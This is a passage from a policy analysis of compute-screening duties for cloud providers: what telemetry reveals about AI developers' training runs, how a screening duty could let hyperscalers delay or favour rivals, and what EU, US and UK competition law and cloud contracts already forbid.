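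The provider knows the number of chips and the running time almost exactly, but it has to estimate peak speed and utilisation. Peak speed depends on numerical precision, and an H100 can do about twice as many calculations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. To estimate utilisation, the provider needs power readings or measurements from inside the machines. Without them, it can only work out an upper limit by assuming that every chip ran at peak speed throughout, which here gives 4.7 × 10²⁶ calculations.

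That ceiling covers everything the customer did with the chips. The customer could have trained one very large model or a dozen smaller ones, or used half the cluster to serve its users. Measuring traffic between machines helps distinguish these cases, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job.

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed of computing as well as the total, so that they can spot a run split between clouds. But such a rule needs a sensible threshold. At 16-bit precision, the cluster in the example has a capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which is below the 10²⁰ that the executive order used to define a large cluster. In less than two months, it could have trained a model above the order's threshold for total calculations without counting as a large cluster.

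### What a competitor could learn

Researchers who promote telemetry for screening often describe it as preserving privacy. Rahman and Tajdari do so because their readings contain nothing about the model's weights, its training data or the settings of the run. The readings do omit these, but they are good at revealing that a developer is training a model, how large the project is and when it will end, all of which the developer may also want to hide.

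Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this information is worth to a competitor, but an analyst at a rival lab would probably find it useful.

The clearest signal is the scale of the next model. Heim and colleagues note that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last one. If a customer's biggest job used ten times as much as its previous biggest, the customer is probably preparing a new generation rather than a minor update. The analyst could then use published research on how performance improves with computing to make a rough guess at how capable the model will be, although better training methods can make that guess badly wrong.

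The provider can also use the records to estimate when the model will be ready. A reservation for 60,000 chips has an end date, and as it approaches, the steady load of training may give way to smaller jobs for fine-tuning and testing, and then to the irregular load of a product with users. A competitor that knew the timing a month or two ahead could bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or sign up important customers on long contracts.

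The provider could also see signs of setbacks in power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that a site's power can fall from nearly full to 20–25 percent within seconds when many chips go idle, then recover just as fast. Short dips like this are normal. A stop of several hours followed by a return to full power looks more like a failure and a restart from a saved copy of the model, and repeated stops of this kind suggest a project in trouble. If the customer then gave up most of its chips early, the provider could reasonably suspect that the customer had abandoned the run.

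Over a longer period, the mix of jobs would give clues about a lab's strategy. A lab that switched from one enormous run to many medium-sized ones would probably have changed its research plans. The measurements might also hint at the model's design. The MIT Supercloud result suggests that different architectures leave different traces, at least under controlled conditions, and Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of training varies with the model's size and how developers spread it over the chips. However, inferring the design of an unknown frontier model from this rhythm would be much harder, and these studies don't attempt it.

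The provider would still lack the most valuable secrets. It wouldn't know what was in the training data, which new methods the developer had discovered, or whether the finished model was any good, since an expensive run can produce a disappointing one. Telemetry is therefore likely to help the provider plan against a competitor, but to be nearly useless for copying the competitor's work.

A provider sees only the part of a developer's work that it hosts, so Google might mistake a developer's move to Amazon for a cancelled project. If providers shared usage figures to catch training runs split between them, each would learn much about the work it doesn't host.

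### What partners already know

Investment can give a cloud company a much closer view than hosting does. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. FTC staff described their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The published version blacks out many names, so it often isn't clear which company a finding is about.

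Telemetry reveals very little of what some cloud companies could learn through their partnerships with developers. At least two of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. The documents also mentioned access to the specifications of leading models and the methods for developing them. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

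At least one partnership contract also required the developer to share financial and performance data, and one cloud company received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Developers met regularly with their hosts to deal with technical problems that were delaying their work. A host could learn at these meetings that a run had failed, without needing power readings.

Some of the documents show that the cloud companies valued this knowledge and meant to use it to compete. One company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need, and expected the insight to help it against a competitor. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own model was good enough. One of the five companies referred in an internal document to the risk of cloud partners "cloning" their partners' research. This is the best public evidence that cloud companies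 consider inside knowledge of AI developers commercially valuable, and it's stronger than any argument about what telemetry might reveal, though most of it concerns information that developers had agreed to share.

The FTC's staff also noted that cloud companies can learn about developers outside the partnerships through their model marketplaces. These marketplaces carry models from many developers, including the cloud companies themselves, and each owner can see which models are popular and how much people use them. At least one company compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and based business decisions on the results. The data covered finished products, not training runs, but the company was using its platform data to plan for products that compete with those of its customers.

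The study is limited as evidence about the present because the companies supplied documents only up to September 2024, and their relationships have changed a good deal since then. The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The law firm Troutman considers the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025), but that doubt is about what the government will do with the findings and doesn't make the documents less informative.

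### What a screening duty would add

A hyperscaler might learn very little from screening a close partner. Amazon invests in Anthropic, designs chips with its help and hosts its training, so it probably knows more about Anthropic's plans than any official form would require Anthropic to disclose. A screening duty would make the biggest difference to a developer that only rents chips and has no partnership with their owner. That developer hasn't agreed to share information or received investment in return for doing so, but it would still have to answer the provider's questions.

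The most important new information would be the declared purpose of a job. A provider can see from billing records and telemetry that a customer is using 60,000 chips at full capacity, but it often can't tell whether the customer is training its next flagship model or running a set of experiments. The procedure that Heim and colleagues propose would require the customer to say which. If the provider doubts the answer, it can ask for an explanation or evidence, much as a bank asks about a suspicious payment.

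Some duties would also require providers to ask about a customer's plans. Ordinary reservations give only an indirect idea of a developer's schedule. To file the reports in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, for instance, providers would have had to ask foreign customers for their expected start and end dates. A provider that competes with its customer could then learn the likely finish date without inferring it from power readings.

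Identity checks would also give the provider information about who owns a customer. Anthropic has published the names of its main shareholders, so a check would reveal little new about its ownership. But a young private company may have investors it prefers not to name, or may be negotiating with new ones. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks use for high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own or control a company. A government would understandably want such a report on a shell company that might be hiding a foreign military buyer, but a start-up would be right to feel uneasy if the cloud provider commissioning the report also owned a competing lab.

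A duty to screen would also make the provider look more closely at the data it already has. Today a provider can leave most of its telemetry unexamined as long as the machines work properly. Under a screening law, its staff would have to study the largest jobs and record what they found. Contracts and competition law may limit what else the company can do with the results.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could protect customers' privacy by reporting to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of passing on all their measurements. This would keep a lot of sensitive information from officials, but the provider would still have to collect and examine all the measurements before deciding whether to report anything.

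## Could a screening duty help a provider delay or refuse a rival?

Yes, and less visible methods, such as delay, would probably work best. A cloud company that refused to host OpenAI would start a public fight with a customer that can afford good lawyers. If it instead spent five weeks on a one-week review, it could say it was being careful, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. It is less clear whether a hyperscaler would want to slow a rival down, because these rivals pay it enormous sums and it often owns part of them.

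### How a review becomes a delay

The bluntest way for a provider to hinder a rival is to refuse its work. Under the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues describe, a provider would withhold large amounts of computing until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained any approval the law required. The provider would have to judge whether the proof was good enough. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could add safety conditions to their own terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. A provider could then refuse a rival under rules it had written itself. However, a refusal has a date and a stated reason, and the customer can challenge it directly before a regulator or a court.

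Slow reviews are much harder to challenge. Heim and colleagues would let a provider restrict a job that raises red flags until someone has investigated, as a payment company holds a suspicious transaction. Unless the law sets a deadline, the investigation can last as long as the provider has questions. Even a partial restriction can cause a long delay. Suppose a 90-day training run has 30 days left and the provider withdraws a third of the chips. The remaining work would then take at least 45 days, and the developer's engineers would have to reorganise the job to fit a smaller cluster.

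Screening questions can delay a customer even when each one is reasonable. The provider might ask who owns a subsidiary, why the job needs so many chips, or why the traffic between machines changed last week. If the customer's lawyers take a week to clear each answer and the provider's staff take a week to read it, three rounds of questions take six weeks. The customer can speed this up by answering more fully than it has to, but that tells a competitor more about its plans.

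A classifier's false alarms could give a provider a pretext to suspend a rival's job. With a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, about what Rahman and Tajdari achieved, a developer that ran 40 large inference jobs in a year would have roughly a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm for undeclared training (assuming the errors were independent). The provider could choose which alarms to take seriously, clearing one customer's in an afternoon but suspending a rival's job while staff investigated.

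A provider could also hold outsiders to a stricter standard than its own lab by counting their compute differently, even if the law set a single threshold for everyone. In the earlier example of 60,000 H100 chips, a job at 34 percent utilisation reached the reporting threshold after 57 days. If the provider used measured utilisation for its own lab but assumed that a rival's chips ran at peak speed, the rival's identical job would reach the threshold after 19 days. Both methods are defensible, and the peak-speed assumption is the natural one for a customer whose machines the provider can't measure.

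Some delays would result from caution rather than ill will. If the law punishes a provider for approving a dangerous run but not for holding up a safe one, a cautious compliance officer will hold up anything doubtful. Rivals' jobs will seem doubtful more often than the provider's own, because colleagues can explain an odd power reading informally, while a rival will want a lawyer on the call. The rival loses the same amount of time whatever the motive, and a regulator reading the file afterwards might not be able to tell caution from malice.

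Comparing how a provider treats different customers would help outsiders spot unequal treatment, but cloud contracts make that difficult. Hyperscalers negotiate discounts and credits privately with each large customer (Ramzanali, 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*), so there is often no standard deal to compare with. A developer that suspects unequal treatment would first have to find out what its competitors got.

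### Why a few weeks matter

An AI developer still has to pay its bills while it waits for a provider to screen its training run. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about $1.4 billion a week across all its suppliers. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like.

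Who pays for a suspended cluster depends on the contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes minimum payments to the three hyperscalers whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If a provider took chips away during a review, it would presumably stop earning from them. If it left the chips assigned to the customer but told the customer not to start the job, it might be able to argue that it had delivered them. A screening law would need to settle who pays in that case, because otherwise a developer could have to pay a competitor for machines the competitor had forbidden it to use.

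Timing matters because customers are free to leave. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors', though he also mentions seasonal effects. If he is right, falling behind for even a few months can slow a developer's revenue growth.

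At 45 percent growth a quarter, a delay that pushed the whole growth curve back by four weeks would reduce revenue in that quarter by very roughly 11 percent, or $1.8 billion. The estimate is probably too high for one late model, since some growth comes from new customers for existing products. But it leaves out later quarters, when the developer might still be trying to win customers back.

Delaying a training run can also delay later research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using its AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer working this way needs each new model partly to help build the next one, so losing four weeks on one training run would delay the start of work that depended on the finished model.

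Some lost weeks do less harm. Training runs fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons too, and a developer with several providers can move other work forward while it waits. A delay does the most harm to a developer that has one suitable cluster, a launch date its customers know about, and a competitor about to release something similar.

### When interference would pay

A simple condition helps to separate the cases where a provider might be tempted from those where it would be foolish to interfere. Suppose the provider delays a rival's run, and its own lab gains G in extra profit as a result. The provider also takes on three costs:

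- The customer may leave. If the chance of that is p, and the provider would have earned a profit of M from the customer, the expected loss is p·M.
- The provider may face fines, damages and a loss of trust among other customers. F is the expected cost of all these, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.
- If the provider owns a share s of the rival, and the rival loses D, the provider bears s·D of that loss.

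Interference pays only if G > p·M + F + s·D.

Some invented figures show how a screening duty could change the result. If M is $6 billion, p is 0.5, F is $1 billion, s is 0.1 and D is $5 billion, the three costs are $3 billion, $1 billion and $0.5 billion, so the provider's own lab would have to gain more than $4.5 billion. If the law requires screening and gives the provider a respectable reason for the delay, p might fall to 0.1, because the customer is less sure that it has been wronged and would face similar checks elsewhere. F might fall to $0.2 billion, because penalties also become less likely. The lab would then have to gain more than $1.3 billion.

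| Invented case ($ billion) | p·M | F | s·D | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening duty | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Screening duty | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| No duty, but a contract ties the customer down | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Screening duty, provider owns no stake | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Most of the fall from $4.5 billion to $1.3 billion comes from the drop in p, so it matters how free customers are to leave. The largest may already have little freedom to do so. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes infrastructure agreements with six partners, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. For a customer bound by such agreements, p is already low, and a screening duty would lower the bar only from $2.1 billion to $1.3 billion. But M should also include future contracts, and a developer that can't leave this year can still place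 its next order elsewhere.

The stake matters more than it did with the invented figures. If a delay took 1 percent off the value of Amazon's $161 billion holding in Anthropic, Amazon would lose $1.6 billion. That loss alone is more than the $1.3 billion bar. Amazon would need a very large gain for its Nova models to make up for it, so it is unlikely to sabotage Anthropic.

Google and OpenAI are a more worrying pair. Google has a leading family of models, Gemini, and no known stake in OpenAI, so s is zero. It also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, and a setback for OpenAI could raise the value of that holding. If Anthropic's value rose by 1 percent, Google would gain about $1.5 billion, before counting any benefit to Gemini. These incentives matter only if OpenAI trains models on Google's cloud, which isn't publicly known. Microsoft has less to gain from delaying Anthropic, because its own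 models are weaker and many of the customers Anthropic lost would go to OpenAI or Google. It would still benefit from OpenAI's gains through its shareholding.

The condition is too simple because it treats each company as a single decision-maker. The managers of a cloud business want revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they may not care much about the company's own AI lab. They could be an obstacle to interference, unless the lab's managers had more influence over the screening team.

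A screening duty could also raise F. Today a provider can be slow to deliver chips without explaining why. A law could require it to record when and why each review began and who decided the outcome, and could punish unjustified delays. With the other figures in the second row of the table unchanged, F would have to rise to $3.4 billion to restore the original bar of $4.5 billion. An increase that large would require heavy penalties, a good chance of detection, or both.

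### The temptation to approve too much

The same financial ties can lead a provider to overlook a run it should report. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where a provider and a developer are the same company or close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny for such pairs and suggest a whistleblower scheme could help.

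A provider could hide leniency as easily as it could hide obstruction. If it assumed 20 percent utilisation instead of 34 for the same 60,000 chips, it would estimate a 90-day run at about 0.93 × 10²⁶ calculations, just under the reporting threshold. Its staff could also accept a vague description of the job or blame an alarm on a faulty sensor.

Anthropic's spending commitments suggest how much business a provider might want to protect. Early in November 2026 its disclosed commitments stood at about $895 billion, and a later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier figure is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. Sean lists firm minimums for the hyperscalers' cloud businesses of at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9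 billion for Microsoft. These minimums make up less than half of the total, but they are very large sums for a single customer.

These figures are revenue, whereas M is profit. If Amazon kept a fifth of its $110 billion as profit, which is another invented figure, M would be $22 billion, nearly four times the amount in the worked example. Amazon also gains when Anthropic's value rises. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, primarily from its Anthropic stock. An Amazon employee who halted Anthropic's biggest training run would put both the profit and the stock gains at risk.

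The condition works in reverse when a provider finds good evidence that a customer is breaking the rules. Reporting it would cost the provider p·M + s·D, but would gain its own lab G and avoid an expected penalty, L, for staying silent. If M is $6 billion, p is 0.5, s is 0.1, D is $5 billion and G is $1 billion, the provider is better off staying silent unless L is more than $2.5 billion.

If every provider has the same duty, though, the customer gains little by moving, and p might fall to 0.1. L would then have to exceed only $0.1 billion. A uniform duty therefore makes both interference and honest enforcement cheaper for a provider, because the customer is less likely to leave. Rules that cover only some providers would do much less to make honest enforcement cheaper, because a customer could leave a strict provider for a lax one.

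Whether a provider is more likely to be too lenient or too obstructive depends on its relationship with the developer. Amazon has strong reasons to be lenient with Anthropic, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. A developer that no large cloud company has invested in has more reason to fear obstruction, especially if its models compete closely with the provider's. A regulator that watched only for unfair refusals would miss cases of undue leniency.

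### What AI companies have done so far

Three well-known episodes bear on how AI companies use their control over customers and what they can see of competitors. None involves a hyperscaler blocking or slowing a rival's training run, so they are only indirect evidence.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf makes AI coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed the expected purchase was the main reason, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

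The Windsurf case is clear evidence that an AI company will quickly drop a customer over its ties to a competitor. It also shows a competitive motive alongside a practical one. If Kaplan had mentioned only the shortage, outsiders would have struggled to show the competitive motive. But Anthropic was selling access to finished models, not renting out chips, and no law had given it any power over Windsurf. Openly declining to supply a competitor also differs from misusing an official duty.

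The second episode concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reports that Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. The two companies investigated whether the group had obtained the data without authorisation, possibly to help train a competing model.

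Microsoft could evidently notice suspicious activity by a competitor of its partner, OpenAI, and was willing to pass on what it saw. That may have been proper, since a company is entitled to protect its partner against a suspected breach of the partner's terms. The activity took place through OpenAI's service, and nothing in the report suggests that Microsoft inspected a DeepSeek training run on Azure.

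Microsoft did not shut DeepSeek out either. In January 2025, while the investigation was still going on, it added DeepSeek's R1 model to Azure's catalogue, which Microsoft said held more than 1,800 models. Heise's *Microsoft launches investigation against DeepSeek* described this as surprising. Microsoft seems to have cared more about selling a popular model to its cloud customers than about keeping a competitor of OpenAI off the platform. However, anyone could host R1, so leaving it out would have achieved little.

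The third episode most resembles the enforcement role in a screening scheme, although the customer wasn't an AI developer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls recorded in mass surveillance of Palestinians. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, led by an outside law firm with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) confirms that date.

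Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data. Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and found evidence about the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft acted before the review was finished. A hyperscaler can therefore cut off a powerful customer under its own terms of service, using the kind of records it would have about any AI developer.

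But Smith also acknowledged that the Guardian's sources knew things Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy commitments. Business records helped Microsoft check an outside allegation rather than discover a violation through routine screening. Microsoft also had no competing product to protect and gave up revenue, so the episode isn't evidence of self-serving enforcement.

The review involved outside lawyers and had an apparently serious purpose, and it took 41 days to produce a partial decision. If a provider paused a 90-day training run for that long, the schedule would grow by nearly half, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

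The military unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report and planned to transfer it to AWS, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An AI developer would find it much harder to move an unfinished training run to another cloud.

These episodes don't show how often hyperscalers obstruct their rivals. A refusal might become public, but a slow review probably wouldn't, because the customer still needs the provider's chips and so has reason to keep quiet. There are better-documented examples of platform owners favouring themselves outside AI, including Amazon's use of its sellers' data and the airline booking systems.

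### Does it help that few customers are affected?

Heim and colleagues' scheme would cover few customers, but they are the hyperscalers' main rivals, so their small number does little to limit the harm to competition. It does make the screeners easier to supervise. If three hyperscalers each reviewed 20 frontier runs a year, a regulator would have 60 cases to follow. A modest team could look at every review that lasted more than a week and ask why a provider had treated a competitor differently from its own lab. Heim and colleagues also want any power to halt training to come with an appeals process. Appeals would have to be decided within days to help a developer in the middle of a run.

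The largest developers could probably make good use of such a process because they have lawyers, several providers and contracts worth billions of dollars. A young developer attempting its first frontier-scale run has much less protection. Suppose the provider expects $50 million in profit from that developer and owns none of its shares. With p at 0.1 and F at $0.2 billion, the possible loss of the customer adds only $5 million to the cost of interfering. The provider may also gain little from interfering, unless the newcomer looks likely to become a serious competitor. In that case, F is almost the newcomer's only protection, and it depends on what the law forbids and how likely anyone is to enforce it.

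## What do competition law and contracts already forbid?

Existing law restricts what a cloud provider can do with a rival's data much more than it restricts delaying the rival's training runs. From June 2027, Amazon and Microsoft will have to obey an EU ban on using their cloud customers' private data to compete with those customers. But no EU, US or UK rule seems to deal specifically with such delays, and standard cloud contracts give providers broad rights to suspend customers.

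### Europe's first cloud gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach their customers. On 8 December 2026, the day Microsoft published its screening plan, the European Commission (the EU's executive) named Amazon a gatekeeper for AWS and Microsoft a gatekeeper for Azure. These were the first cloud services covered by the Act.

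The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Their proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and their heavy investment in AI strengthens their position. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) went further and called the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

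Both companies have six months to comply. According to EUbusiness, a gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches, and the Commission can make a systematic offender sell part of its business. Microsoft's recent revenue is about $90 billion a quarter, so a fine of 10 percent of a year's turnover would be roughly $36 billion. In the worked example of interference above, the expected penalty had to reach $3.4 billion to restore the deterrent that a screening duty had weakened. A one-in-ten chance of a $36 billion fine would be enough. But the first two fines under the Act, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, and a one-in-ten chance of a fine that size would add little to the expected penalty.

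Amazon will challenge the decision in court (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). The company considers the designation wrong on both the facts and the law, and argues that it could deter investment in infrastructure and raise costs for European customers (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). An appeal doesn't by itself suspend the six-month deadline (KBY Technologies, *EU Digital Markets Act*).

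Amazon has grounds to contest gatekeeper designation because neither AWS nor Azure met the Digital Markets Act's usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that cloud companies had escaped designation partly because they sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission relied instead on a broader assessment of size, lock-in and switching costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) objects that businesses don't rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. The Chamber would prefer the EU to use Article 102, its general ban on abusing a dominant position.

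Microsoft objects mainly to the omission of Google. Its spokesperson said that designating Microsoft and AWS while ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini could distort competition. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the omission does mean that the new duties won't apply to Google, the company with the most to gain from hindering OpenAI. *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, from Open Markets Institute Europe, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also calls for an investigation of Google Cloud.

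### Using a rival's data

Tyagi (2026) shows in *Can Europe’s Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein in Cloud Hyperscalers?* that only a few of the DMA's obligations apply to cloud services. The most important one for screening is Article 6(2), which forbids a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they generate or provide through its platform. The ban also covers data that the gatekeeper can infer from those users' commercial activities.

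The Act's preamble confirms that the ban covers data customers generate by using a gatekeeper's cloud, and that it binds the whole company, not only the unit that competes. According to Faisal, a Commission official interpreted it the same way after the designation. Telemetry from a training run therefore seems to be protected data. A provider might argue that power readings describe its own machines and so belong to it. No court has ruled on this argument, but it seems weak because the readings are valuable to a competitor only for what they reveal about the customer's work.

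Article 6(2) restricts how a provider can use the data but doesn't stop it from collecting or examining it. Azure's planners could still use the end date of a reservation to decide who gets the chips next, but Microsoft's MAI team could not use it to time a launch. Screening staff could study the run as closely as the law required, provided nobody used what they learned against the customer. The preamble also lets gatekeepers use aggregated data to provide supporting services such as analytics.

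The ban may not cover most frontier training. The DMA applies to services that gatekeepers offer to business users established in the EU, or to end users there. Mistral, which is French, clearly qualifies. Anthropic and OpenAI have Irish subsidiaries, but the DMA probably doesn't protect a training run when the American parent company rents the cluster in Virginia under an American contract, even if Europeans later use the model.

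The DMA has no general exception for safety. Article 10 lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a particular obligation on grounds of public health or public security. The Commission has three months to decide on a complete request and must review any exemption at least once a year. A provider wouldn't normally need an exemption to screen, because reporting a dangerous run to the authorities isn't competing with the customer. It would need one only to do something the Act forbids, and public security seems unlikely to require, for example, that Amazon pass a rival's schedule to its Nova team.

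### Leaving, and equal treatment

Several other obligations would make it easier for a customer to leave. Gatekeepers must let users switch between software services accessed through the platform, must not set disproportionate conditions for ending a contract, and must make data portable. Article 6(10) also entitles business users to free, continuous access to the data generated by their use of the platform. A developer could use this right to request the readings that triggered a false alarm and contest it, though it is unclear whether the provision covers raw power and network measurements.

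The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) has separate switching rules for all cloud providers, including Google. A customer can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AWS and Microsoft may struggle to follow two sets of rules that differ on enforcement, deadlines and portability. A developer in the middle of a run has a bigger difficulty, since it would have to find another 60,000 chips before it could use its right to move its data and continue the run elsewhere.

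The DMA's fairness rules are narrower than they sound. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing in ranking, indexing and crawling. It might apply to the order in which a cloud marketplace lists AI models, but it wouldn't apply to the order in which a provider reviews training runs. Article 6(12) requires fair and non-discriminatory access only to app stores, search engines and social networks. A provider that cleared its own lab's run in a day and took five weeks over a rival's identical run would probably break neither rule.

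The Commission could change this without a new law. The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026) confirms that a third investigation, into whether the Act's obligations suit cloud services, is still open. After such an investigation, the Commission can extend an existing obligation to another kind of platform. Extending the fair-access duty to cloud rental would help a rival developer most, though "fair" would still have to allow for closer checks on customers who need them.

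### Refusing a rival under US law

In the United States, even a monopolist may normally choose whom it deals with. Section 2 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but courts rarely count a refusal to deal as improper. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner its tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because refusing full-price sales suggested it was willing to lose money to hurt a rival.

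In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court later placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. The facts of *Trinko* are uncomfortably similar to slow screening. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. In 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was leaving their orders unfilled. A customer of one competitor sued, alleging that Verizon was doing this to drive people away from its rivals. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, partly because regulators already supervised Verizon's treatment of competitors and antitrust law had little to add.

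The regulators were much faster than the courts. Verizon agreed to pay $3 million to the US Treasury and owed its competitors another $10 million, while the lawsuit took nearly four years and failed. If a screening law came with an effective regulator, *Trinko* would weaken a rival's antitrust claim, but the rival might get a better remedy from the regulator. If the law created the duty but no supervision, the provider could rely less on *Trinko*, though the rival would still face all the other obstacles.

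A rival developer would first have to prove that the provider had monopoly power or was close to getting it. AWS has little more than a quarter of the worldwide cloud market, and US courts rarely find that a company has a monopoly with less than about half of a market. The rival could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters large enough for frontier training, but it would struggle to prove anyone's share of it. It would have an easier case if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse to serve it, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors and doesn't require a monopoly.

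A provider following a safety law would also have an obvious legitimate reason for a delay, and the rival would have to show that the reason was a pretext. Lawmakers might make a lawsuit harder still. US anti-money-laundering law, the model for Microsoft's plan, gives banks legal immunity when they report suspicious transactions to the government and forbids them to tell the customer. If Congress also copied those two rules, a developer couldn't sue over a mistaken report and might never learn why its job had stopped.

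The FTC, which studied the AI partnerships, can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving a monopoly, but private companies can't sue under that provision. The FTC opened a broad inquiry into Microsoft's cloud, AI and software licensing in late 2024. According to press reports, it was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors by February 2026. It doesn't appear to have brought a case since. The inquiry seems to be mainly about whether Microsoft uses its dominant office and server software to push customers towards Azure, so even a successful case might not help a developer whose training run Azure had delayed.

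### Britain's cloud inquiry

The UK has a more flexible law than the EU but hasn't yet applied it to this problem. Under a 2024 act, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for its conduct. Those rules can prohibit discriminatory terms and stop the company from using its access to data to favour its own products. The CMA could therefore write a rule about how cloud companies review their rivals' training runs. The fixed list of rules in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) doesn't include one.

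In July 2025, a CMA inquiry found that competition in cloud services wasn't working well and recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft this status. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the CMA said the two companies had cut switching fees but must do more, and proposed tougher rules for Microsoft's software. Cheaper switching would help a developer move its next training run to another provider. The CMA doesn't appear to have given either company's cloud business the status, so it can't yet impose conduct rules there. The investigation needed to grant it can take nine months, and the CMA would then have to consult on each rule.

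### What cloud contracts promise

Contracts apply everywhere, including to Google, and a customer can enforce them without waiting for a regulator. The largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and most of those terms are secret. The hyperscalers' standard terms show where negotiations start, and a young developer may have to accept them unchanged.

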